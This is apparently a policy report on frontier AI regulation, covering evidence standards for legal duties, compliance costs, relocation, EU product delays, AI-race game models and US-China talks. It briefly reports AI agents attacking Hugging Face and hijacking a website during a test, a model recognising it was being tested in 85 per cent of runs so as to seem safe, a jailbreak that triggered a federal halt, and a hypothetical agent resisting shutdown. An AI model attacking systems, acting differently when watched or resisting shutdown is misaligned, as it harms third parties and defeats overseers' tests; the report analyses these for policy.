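Weak evidence can justify a legal duty that costs little to meet, and not knowing the risks can justify a duty to provide information about them. Kyle, then the British technology secretary, wrote in a 2025 letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, that the full extent of the risks from AI models was not yet known. This uncertainty is a good reason to require the people who know most about the risks to tell the government what they have found, though it is a poor reason for a ban.

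Legislators also can't assume that developers will keep sharing information voluntarily. AISI needs companies' permission to test their models, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that it might not get the newest ones. If the state requires strong evidence before it acts, and developers hold most of that evidence, a developer can prevent a rule by withholding evidence unless the law requires disclosure.

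A power to halt a model needs stronger evidence to justify it. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion a month to its customers, so that suspending it for 18 days would cost about $600 million. If the suspension were certain to prevent an accident costing $100 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of that accident within those 18 days were above 0.6 per cent, or roughly 12 per cent a year. Officials would need evidence about that particular model, not just a general worry about AI.

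The figure of 18 days comes from the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, officials then settled the matter privately with the company. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a jailbreak alone can't justify a halt, because the same reasoning would halt every model on the market. The department would have needed to show that this jailbreak gave access to something unusually dangerous. Perhaps it could have, but the public had no way to judge.

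Creating a power to halt requires less evidence than using it. A legislature only has to believe that an emergency is possible and that passing a law during one would take too long. It can then require officials to publish their reasons for a halt within days, and let the order lapse unless a court extends it. IFP, a Washington think tank, makes a similar distinction for automated AI research. It thinks some preparatory measures are warranted despite the uncertainty, because the possible risks are serious and a political backlash could produce badly reasoned policies. But it also thinks nobody should decide lightly to slow AI down, since that could mean losing new cures for diseases.

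| Duty | What the evidence has to show | The position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Serious harm is plausible and outsiders lack the facts | Met |
| Incident reporting | Incidents happen and may stay hidden | Met by the Hugging Face attack and the German website that OpenAI's agents hijacked |
| Independent audit | Developers' own checks miss important failures, and auditors would find them | Strong on the first point, thin on the second |
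| Approval before release | A test can tell a dangerous model from a safe one | Doubtful |
| Power to halt | An emergency is possible; for each use, a particular model is dangerous now | Enough to create the power, but each use needs its own case |
| Ban on superintelligence | No available safeguard would give people control | Disputed |

Approval before release works poorly because tests are becoming less informative. According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time of AISI's letter, recognised that it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that such models will increasingly seem safe when they are not. If so, a good result is only weak evidence that a model is safe, though a bad one still counts against it. A licensing authority would then have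 to refuse nearly every model or approve models on weak evidence.

The timing of a duty matters as well as its strength. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and companies now use their best models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. A duty that starts at release would miss both the kind of incident that has already happened and the automated research that worries AISI. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own use of a model.

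Reporting thresholds can leave smaller incidents unreported. In her September 2026 letter in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, had to ask the minister for AI what reporting requirements covered an incident like the one at Hugging Face. California's law did not require a report of that incident. To learn how often small incidents become large ones, a legislature has to collect reports of the small ones.

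### Findings that would change the balance

Researchers could get some of the missing evidence within a year or two. They could repeat the biology trial with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect. If novices with AI completed the whole sequence several times as often as those without it, the case for mandatory safeguards would be much stronger. If they still did no better, legislators would have good reason to concentrate on cyberattacks and loss of control. AISI could also add defenders to its simulated network, and a model that kept succeeding against them would be far more worrying than one that succeeds without defenders present.

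The most alarming finding on loss of control would be an agent that worked to stop its developer from shutting it down, outside any test designed to provoke this, and for longer than its task required. That would supply one of the two elements that Christiano found missing in July. If agents became far more numerous and capable over several years, but compulsory reports showed incidents growing no more serious, that would suggest escalation is rare. Voluntary reports could not show this, because a year with few reported incidents might only mean that companies had stopped reporting them.

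AISI's warning about self-improvement includes a prediction that outsiders could check. If AI is doubling the pace of progress, independent measures of new models should show it during 2027, provided testers get access to the models in time. If developers' agents do more and more of the work but models improve no faster than before, the bottlenecks that de Zoete and Burnikell mentioned are probably real, and governments have longer to prepare than the letter implies.

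## Do frontier rules drive away developers, investment and products?

As of December 2026, there is little evidence that frontier laws drive developers away. AI companies expanded in California after SB 53 took effect, and the best-known delays of AI products in Europe came from disputes over privacy and competition law. But the frontier laws in force are mild, so their effects are weak evidence of what a licensing requirement or a strict liability rule would do.

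### What a company escapes by moving

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where the company has its offices. The revenue test includes affiliates, which the statute's text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as any person under common control, "directly or indirectly", so a developer couldn't get under the threshold by putting its models in a Nevada subsidiary. The EU's AI Act is more explicit, and covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. American states have less freedom to regulate outsiders, but they still have considerable freedom when a product is sold to their residents. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states.

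A developer that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers might escape some duties on models it uses only internally, because California's authority over a company with no staff or computers in the state is more doubtful.

Giving up those customers to escape the other duties would be expensive for a business with very high fixed costs. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, estimates that the cost of training a single frontier model rose from $1,000 in 2017 to nearly $200 million in 2024, and says a developer needs a very large market to recover that much. Leaving a market recovers none of the money already spent on training. Suppose a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns a tenth of it in California and spends $20 million a year serving its customers there. It would lose $30 million a year by leaving, so it should stay unless compliance costs more than that.

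Relocation is a poor measure of a law's burden, because a law that covers every seller can cost companies a lot without giving any of them a reason to move. The burden would show up in withheld products, late launches and lower profits, which are better measures.

### California after SB 53

OpenAI warned in a 2024 letter that SB 1047 would push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. SB 53, the milder law that the state passed instead, took effect in January 2026. That month Anthropic leased 420,000 square feet of offices in central San Francisco, and OpenAI already occupied nearly a million elsewhere in the city, according to Commercial Observer's *San Francisco Office Demand Set to Climb 15% in 2026* (2026). Tenants of all kinds leased 3.8 million square feet in San Francisco in the first quarter, the most in any quarter since 2014. The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides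 AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026) reports that leasing was on course to reach about 15 million square feet for the year, close to a peak from 1996.

Some AI companies that started in San Francisco, including OpenAI, also took space in Silicon Valley (Neely, *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*, 2026). New York passed its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. In the next quarter, AI companies leased 415,000 square feet in New York City, twice as much as in all of 2025 (Commercial Observer, *San Francisco’s AI Leasing Leads National Office Demand in Q1*, 2026).

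Developers also kept releasing models to Californians. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of a federal order, not SB 53.

All this counts against the idea that a frontier law must cause an exodus, but it is weak evidence about the effect of SB 53. San Francisco's leasing had already jumped 59 per cent in 2025, before the law took effect, so comparing the two years mostly measures the AI boom. These figures can't show whether companies would have leased a tenth more space without SB 53. Office space is also only a rough guide to hiring, and leasing figures don't count founders who chose to start in Texas. Above all, OpenAI's forecast was about SB 1047, which never became law, so the forecast was never tested.

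Some figures show companies leaving California. In 2026 Texas overtook it as the state with the most Fortune 500 headquarters, by 57 to 56 (Altus, 2026, *California loses Fortune 500 crown to Texas as billionaire tax threat looms*). Fox Business' *Billionaires and businesses fuel growing exodus from blue states* lists companies that have moved or plan to, including Chevron, Public Storage and Yamaha's American arm, none of which trains frontier models. The closest case is Elon Musk, who announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and X would move to Texas. He cited policy concerns, but he publicly supported SB 1047 a month later, so frontier regulation is very unlikely to have been his reason.

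Founders may also leave California because of taxes. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a proposed tax on billionaires' wealth. IBTimes UK's *The Exodus Continues* (2026) reports that the measure's opponents had raised more than $129 million by August, and advises smaller businesses to move their legal home before taxes rise. A founder who left that year could have done so because of the tax, SB 53 or house prices, and a count of departures can't distinguish between these reasons.

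By late 2026 there were a few signs of a slowdown. *AI熱潮降溫*, an article in the Chinese-language World Journal, reports that Meta was considering subletting about 160,000 square feet of its San Francisco offices after cutting about 8,000 jobs worldwide in May. It also reports that 83 AI companies were looking for 3.3 million square feet in the city, so other tenants could easily fill the space.

### AI products that reached Europe late

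Europeans have waited longer for some AI products, but in the best-documented cases the dispute was about data protection law (the GDPR) or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals.

| Product | Law in dispute | First launch | Arrival in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | GDPR | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | GDPR | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features |
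| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | DMA | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones | DMA | September 2026 | No date announced at launch |

Google launched Bard late in the EU because the Irish data protection regulator, which supervises the company there, said Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Google released Bard in Britain in March 2023, although British data protection law was still almost identical to the EU's. The delay therefore depended on how the Irish regulator applied the GDPR as well as on the law's wording, and perhaps also on how much Google stood to lose from a dispute covering 27 countries.

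Apple and the European Commission blame each other for Siri's delay in the EU. Apple says the Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission rejected its plan for a gradual 18-month introduction. The Commission's spokesman replied that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption and that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stopped it from launching, as Chan (2026) reports in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. Both accounts can be partly true. The law made the version Apple wanted to sell illegal or risky, and Apple chose to wait rather than sell a different one. Apple also has an interest in making its customers angry with Brussels, so its statements are partly bargaining. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes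 that the restrictions don't apply in Britain, and that Chinese users are waiting as well.

Meta's case is less clear. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Press reports at the time linked the decision mainly to the GDPR and the use of Europeans' posts for training, but Meta's complaint was general enough that it could also have included the AI Act.

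The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Five days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States simultaneously. That month Gounardes and Bores (2025), who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had chosen to sign the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply. The sponsors wanted to show that developers could operate under such rules. The signatures suggest that these companies preferred complying to leaving, but they don't show that compliance is cheap, because the Act binds a company whether it signs or not, and the Commission could not impose fines under these provisions until August 2026.

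### What the GDPR did to start-ups and apps

Economists have studied the GDPR far more closely than any AI law, and some of their results are bad for Europe. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in American deals from the change in European ones to remove the effect of anything that influenced both equally. In the first version of their paper, from 2018, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent.

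The data for those estimates ended about four months after the law took effect, so some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. The comparison can also overstate Europe's loss, because an investor who moved $1 million from Berlin to Boston in response to the GDPR would reduce European investment by $1 million but widen the gap between the two places by $2 million. Even a temporary shift of this kind, though, matters to a European legislator who worries about attracting developers.

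Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the missing apps would have failed anyway, but nobody can tell before launch which apps will succeed, so halving the number of entrants also removes some that would have become popular. They estimated that in the long run the drop in new apps lowered both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third. Because most apps are available in Europe, the study had no large unaffected group for comparison, and other changes to the Play Store in 2018 could account for part of the effect.

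These studies are good evidence that a costly law can reduce investment and entry, but they are an imperfect guide to SB 53. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with a free app and no revenue, for whom a small fixed cost is enough to make the app not worth keeping. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on requiring developers to argue formally that a system is safe, expects the cost of compliance to fall on a handful of well-funded companies, though it says frontier development may not stay so concentrated. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, a training run large enough to fall under SB 53 would cost tens of millions of dollars, far more than an early-stage start-up could afford. The GDPR also restricts the use of personal data for advertising, which many apps depend on for revenue, while a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't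 restrict how a developer makes money.

The comparison with the GDPR could also understate the harm to small companies. Apps don't need a data protection authority's approval before release. A frontier law that required approval could delay a model that thousands of businesses depend on, and its effects on small companies might then be worse than the GDPR's, even though the law covered only a few large ones.

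### The price of compliance

Published estimates of how much work it takes to comply with frontier rules are rough, and they come from organisations that had taken sides. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, opposed the RAISE Act. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He took the wide range as a sign that the law's costs were unpredictable. The estimates were based on the June 2025 version of the bill, which required outside audits.

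The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put this at about €1.4 million for each of the largest models, or 0.07 per cent of the investment in the model. The estimate assumed extra staff for testing at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation that the model fails once and has to repeat, and a system for documentation and quality control. The final Act and its code of practice contain different duties, so this estimate too is only a guide.

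This report converts Rinehart's hours to dollars at $250 an hour, which is close to the highest salary in The Future Society's calculation. For the EU estimate, it assumes that a company releases four of the largest models a year and that a euro is worth $1.15.

| Estimate | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first year | $0.3–0.7 million | 0.05–0.14% | 0.001–0.004% |
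| RAISE Act, later years | $0.07–0.4 million | 0.01–0.08% | under 0.002% |
| EU draft, four models a year | $6.5 million | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| RAISE Act, first year, if the highest estimate is ten times too low | $7 million | 1.4% | 0.04% |

A company at the $500 million threshold would notice the larger costs but would be unlikely to leave a major market over them. A leading laboratory with $20 billion in revenue would barely notice any of them. A lower threshold would cover companies for which these costs are a larger share of revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and for a company of that size Rinehart's highest first-year figure would be 0.7 per cent of revenue.

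New York has since amended the RAISE Act to match California's revenue threshold and cut its maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares the remaining differences clause by clause. A developer could probably meet most of both laws with one safety framework, so the complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for these two.

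A stricter law that required approval before release could also cost a developer far more in delayed sales than in staff time. Suppose a new model would raise the $20 billion laboratory's revenue by a tenth, or $2 billion a year. Each week's delay would then cost it about $38 million in sales, more than fifty times the highest estimate of first-year staff costs under the RAISE Act. SB 53 imposes no such delay.

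### Electricity, engineers and copyright

Companies choose where to build for many reasons, most of which involve more money than these compliance costs. For example, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If electricity costs $50 more per megawatt-hour in one country than in another, the owner pays about $44 million more a year there.

Britain is a useful example because it had no frontier law. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a data-centre project in north-east England with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British company Nscale. It was to start with 8,000 AI chips and might grow to 31,000. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment.

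The word "regulation" in that statement apparently refers to Britain's rules on AI and copyright, which determine whether developers may train on protected works without permission, rather than to frontier rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* both identify copyright as the issue. Computer Weekly also suggests that wider uncertainties played a part, and Bloomberg notes that OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before selling shares to the public. A company in that position has reason to mention the causes a government could fix and to say less about its own finances. The episode shows that regulation can affect investment, but it doesn't support the claim that a frontier safety law would have done so, and Britain had no such law when the project was paused.

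Access to skilled people seems to matter most in deciding where AI companies put research offices. Masiello (2026), an office-market executive, writes in *AI Is Rewiring the Office-Leasing Playbook* that AI companies gather where senior engineers already are, but also describes growth in Seattle and Austin. Boston has excellent universities and no state frontier law, yet AI companies have leased less than 3.7 million square feet there since 2019, compared with more than 10 million each in San Francisco and Silicon Valley, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Cambridge Plays Catch-up in AI Office Space Race*. Most of that gap opened before any state had a frontier law, so it mainly reflects where the industry started.

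Capital is just as unevenly spread. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. Neither country had a frontier AI law that year. Even a rule that drove away a tenth of Britain's investment would explain little of a gap that large, though losing $450 million a year would still be serious for the country.

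### What would settle the question

The most useful missing record is a list of launch dates showing when Californians, other Americans, Britons and EU residents got access to each major model and product, and what the company told regulators about any delay. Researchers could then compare models from the same company above and below the AI Act's computing threshold. The GDPR and the DMA apply to both groups, so if only the larger models started arriving later in the EU after August 2025, the frontier duties would be the most likely cause.

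California's law took effect in January 2026 and enforcement in New York begins in January 2027, so researchers could compare the states to study the effect on jobs and offices. They could track where each covered company advertises new research posts and check whether its hiring shifts away from a state when that state's law becomes binding. Smaller AI companies, which the laws mostly exempt, could serve as the control group. But there are so few frontier developers that one founder's decision to open a laboratory in Seattle could change the result, and no statistical method can correct for that.

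Companies' own records would help more. A legislature could require large developers to report how many hours they spend complying with each law and how many days it delayed a release, and could inspect samples of the records to prevent inflated numbers. It could also ask whether any developer had stopped a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations, or withheld a model from Californians, to avoid SB 53. Because so few companies are involved, one documented case would be better evidence of harm than another year of data on office leases.

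## Can one country's rules reduce a global risk while rivals race on?

Even if safety rules don't drive any developers out of a country, they could slow those developers down while foreign rivals carry on. This objection is usually raised about the United States and China. It is a serious objection to a long American pause in training, but a weak one to requiring developers to publish a safety plan, which takes hardly any time away from research. Countries with few frontier developers have a different problem, because their rules may not affect global risk at all.

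### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each restrain their AI developers or let them race. If both restrain them, each country gets benefits worth 5. If only one lets them race, it gets 7 and the other gets 1, because a lead brings military and commercial advantages. If both let them race, neither gains a lead, and haste reduces each country's benefit to 4.

| | B restrains | B races |
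|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 4 each, though they would have got 5 each if neither had raced.

Now suppose that each country that races adds a risk of a disaster that would harm both equally, with an expected loss of *d* to each. By racing, A gains 2 if B restrains and 3 if B races, but loses *d*.

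| Expected loss *d* | A's better choice if B restrains | A's better choice if B races |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Race | Race |
| Between 2 and 3 | Restrain | Race |
| More than 3 | Restrain | Restrain |

A small danger makes everyone worse off without changing what anyone does. If *d* is 1, both countries still race and end up with 2 each. If *d* is 2.5, each would choose restraint if it could trust the other to do the same, so an agreement could last without penalties. If *d* is 4, each does better by choosing restraint even if its rival races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

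*To regulate or not* (2019) assumes in its model of an AI race that a disaster hurts only the country that caused it. Country A would make the same choices if the harm spread, but each country would then also suffer from a risk that only its rival can reduce.

The bottom row of the table depends on each racer adding its own risk. If one racer makes the disaster as likely as two would, A can't reduce the danger by stopping once B has started. A then gains 3 by racing, at no extra risk, however terrible the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which rivals race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The value of a unilateral rule therefore depends heavily on whether it reduces the danger or only changes who causes it.

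### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

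If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the safety level. The next table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
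| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities is dangerous here because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding more teams usually increases the danger too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner of a large field will then probably be skilled enough not to need to take risks.

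The paper does not model a regulator, but one is easy to add. If two teams know each other's capabilities, which differ by 0.5, and *e* is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader's government requires 0.6, the rival can win with a safety level just below 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90 per cent. If the government requires complete safety, the rival wins with a level just below 0.5, so the other country has the AI and the chance of disaster is about the same as without the rule.

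This is a serious argument against unilateral rules, but it holds only if enmity is extreme and a rival can make up its whole deficit by being reckless. If *e* is 0.5, the same leader can choose complete safety without losing out, even with no rule. The model also leaves out negotiation and reactions to accidents, because teams choose only once, and it doesn't let them copy one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster harms every competitor equally. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a careful loser contributes nothing to safety.

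### When every laboratory adds to the danger

Gan (2026) drops that last assumption in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A faster laboratory is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it bears only a third of the extra risk it creates. When the laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on capability and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent.

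The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the only result is the comparison between racing and restraint. If the risk from racing is 25 per cent instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent.

If only one laboratory adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This 18-point reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. Unilateral restraint helps in this model because each laboratory that slows down removes some of the danger, whereas in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model it may only let a careless rival win.

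Gan also reports a result that favours milder rules. If every laboratory raises its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, with no limit on speed, the risk falls to 54 per cent, even though the laboratories respond by racing faster. A single government could impose that requirement on the laboratories under its authority but not on a foreign rival, which the paper doesn't model.

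The two papers seem to disagree about openness because they consider different kinds of it. In the older one, knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger, because learning that a rival is close intensifies the race. In Gan's, the laboratories slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if all of them publish their capability findings immediately, because nobody can get ahead. A law that made developers announce how capable their secret models were, but not how they built them, could therefore raise the danger. SB 53's safety frameworks reveal much less than such a law would.

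### Would rules hand the lead to China?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own interests. On the racing view it describes, a country should avoid rules that slow its own frontier developers and should try to slow its competitors. The first recommendation can be tested by comparing the size of the American lead with the time a rule would take from it.

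Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports a similar view from Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

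Seven months is about 30 weeks. The table gives rough guesses, not measurements, of how much of that time each duty might use.

| Duty | Delay to a release | Delay to research |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents | Less than a week | None |
| Yearly independent audit | 0–2 weeks | None |
| Official testing before release | 2–8 weeks | None, if training may continue |
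| Approval before each training run | 4–12 weeks | 4–12 weeks |
| Six-month training pause | Up to 26 weeks | 26 weeks |

Paperwork adds almost no delay because staff can do it while a model trains. Even Rinehart's highest estimate for the RAISE Act is about a year and a half of one person's work, which a large company can divide among several people. Delaying a release keeps the new model from customers, including those who need it to defend their computers. But in the meantime, the developer can use the model to build the next one, and foreign companies can't study or imitate it.

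Delays to training set a company back much more because they add up. If each approval takes eight weeks and a company trains two generations of models a year, it loses 16 weeks a year. A 30-week lead would be gone in about two years if Chinese developers kept their pace.

Rivals might not keep up their pace if the leader pauses, because a follower learns partly from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that advances through its own research and by copying the leader's discoveries, so its progress slows as the gap closes. The model takes from the AI Futures Project the assumption that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. This implies that copying accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. A six-month American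 pause would therefore preserve the lead in the first case but lose it in the second.

A rule's timing matters as well as its length. Gan finds that some rules, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world as a whole. These rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the race, when a follower that is still racing can catch up by using very capable and less safe systems.

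A country can regulate AI at home while also slowing its competitor, and slowing the competitor may reduce the competitive disadvantage of regulating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own AI chips are "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. If such controls work, a follower needs longer to catch up, and the United States has more room for safety rules. A legislator who supports strict chip controls therefore has less reason to fear that a few weeks of testing would lose the race.

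### Rules in countries with few developers

A small country's rule may do little to reduce global risk, even if no rival overtakes anyone. If a country hosts 5 per cent of the world's frontier research and its rule removes 20 per cent of the danger from that research, global risk falls by 1 per cent, or by less if some of the work moves abroad. Meanwhile, the burden of any delay to products falls entirely on the country's own residents.

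A country can regulate foreign developers who want to sell there, but this works better for some duties than for others. The laboratory in the earlier example expects its new model to bring in an extra $2 billion a year. If 4 per cent of that comes from Britain, delaying only the British launch would cost it about $1.5 million a week in sales, compared with about $38 million for a worldwide delay. If Britain required prior approval, the company would therefore almost certainly launch elsewhere first, and Britons would wait without making anyone else safer. A published safety plan is harder to confine to Britain, because the company sells the same model everywhere.

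Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called the wider pattern the *Brussels effect* in 2012. Companies follow European rules worldwide if they can't afford to leave the European market and one strict system costs less to run than two. The GDPR has had this effect on some companies but not others. In 2018 Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers everywhere, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones.

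Rules about how developers train a frontier model or protect its weights should spread fairly well by Bradford's test. Training a second version for Europe could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and guarding only the European copy of the weights would leave the same weights exposed elsewhere. Rules about launch dates or filters on users' requests are less likely to spread, because companies can easily vary these by country. Britain could achieve less this way on its own because its market is much smaller than the EU's.

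Legislatures can also copy one another. New York amended the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, and OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the EU's code of practice. But copying spreads a weak standard as easily as a strong one, and so far the American states have mostly copied disclosure requirements.

Testing offers a small country more influence for its size. If the AI Security Institute finds a dangerous flaw before release, the developer can fix it for every customer worldwide. The British government has achieved this without a licensing law, though it depends on companies' consent. So while a country's small size is a good argument against a unilateral pause or a slow licence, it is a poor argument against testing and disclosure.

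### What an agreement would need

An international agreement could bind rivals that a domestic law can't. The AI Futures Project has proposed one, called Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited facilities.

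Inspectors must also catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond, and Gan shows why this gets harder the longer a pause lasts. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes training can reach the frozen frontier sooner. In the paper's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Deterring a breakout then takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

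| Conditions in Gan's example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |

All of these fall well short of Plan A's 60 months, though they rest on invented values for what each country gains. The model also includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the risk that inspectors who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model will learn military or commercial secrets there. A government may refuse to let them in for that reason alone.

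The US-China dialogue has much more modest aims. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the two governments held a first exchange just before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. At the end of the visit they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Neither announcement defines what counts as an incident.

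In November Bessent said the United States and China also expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

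Trump has sent mixed signals about going further. He told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but VOA reports that he has also said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency and plans to discuss control of AI.

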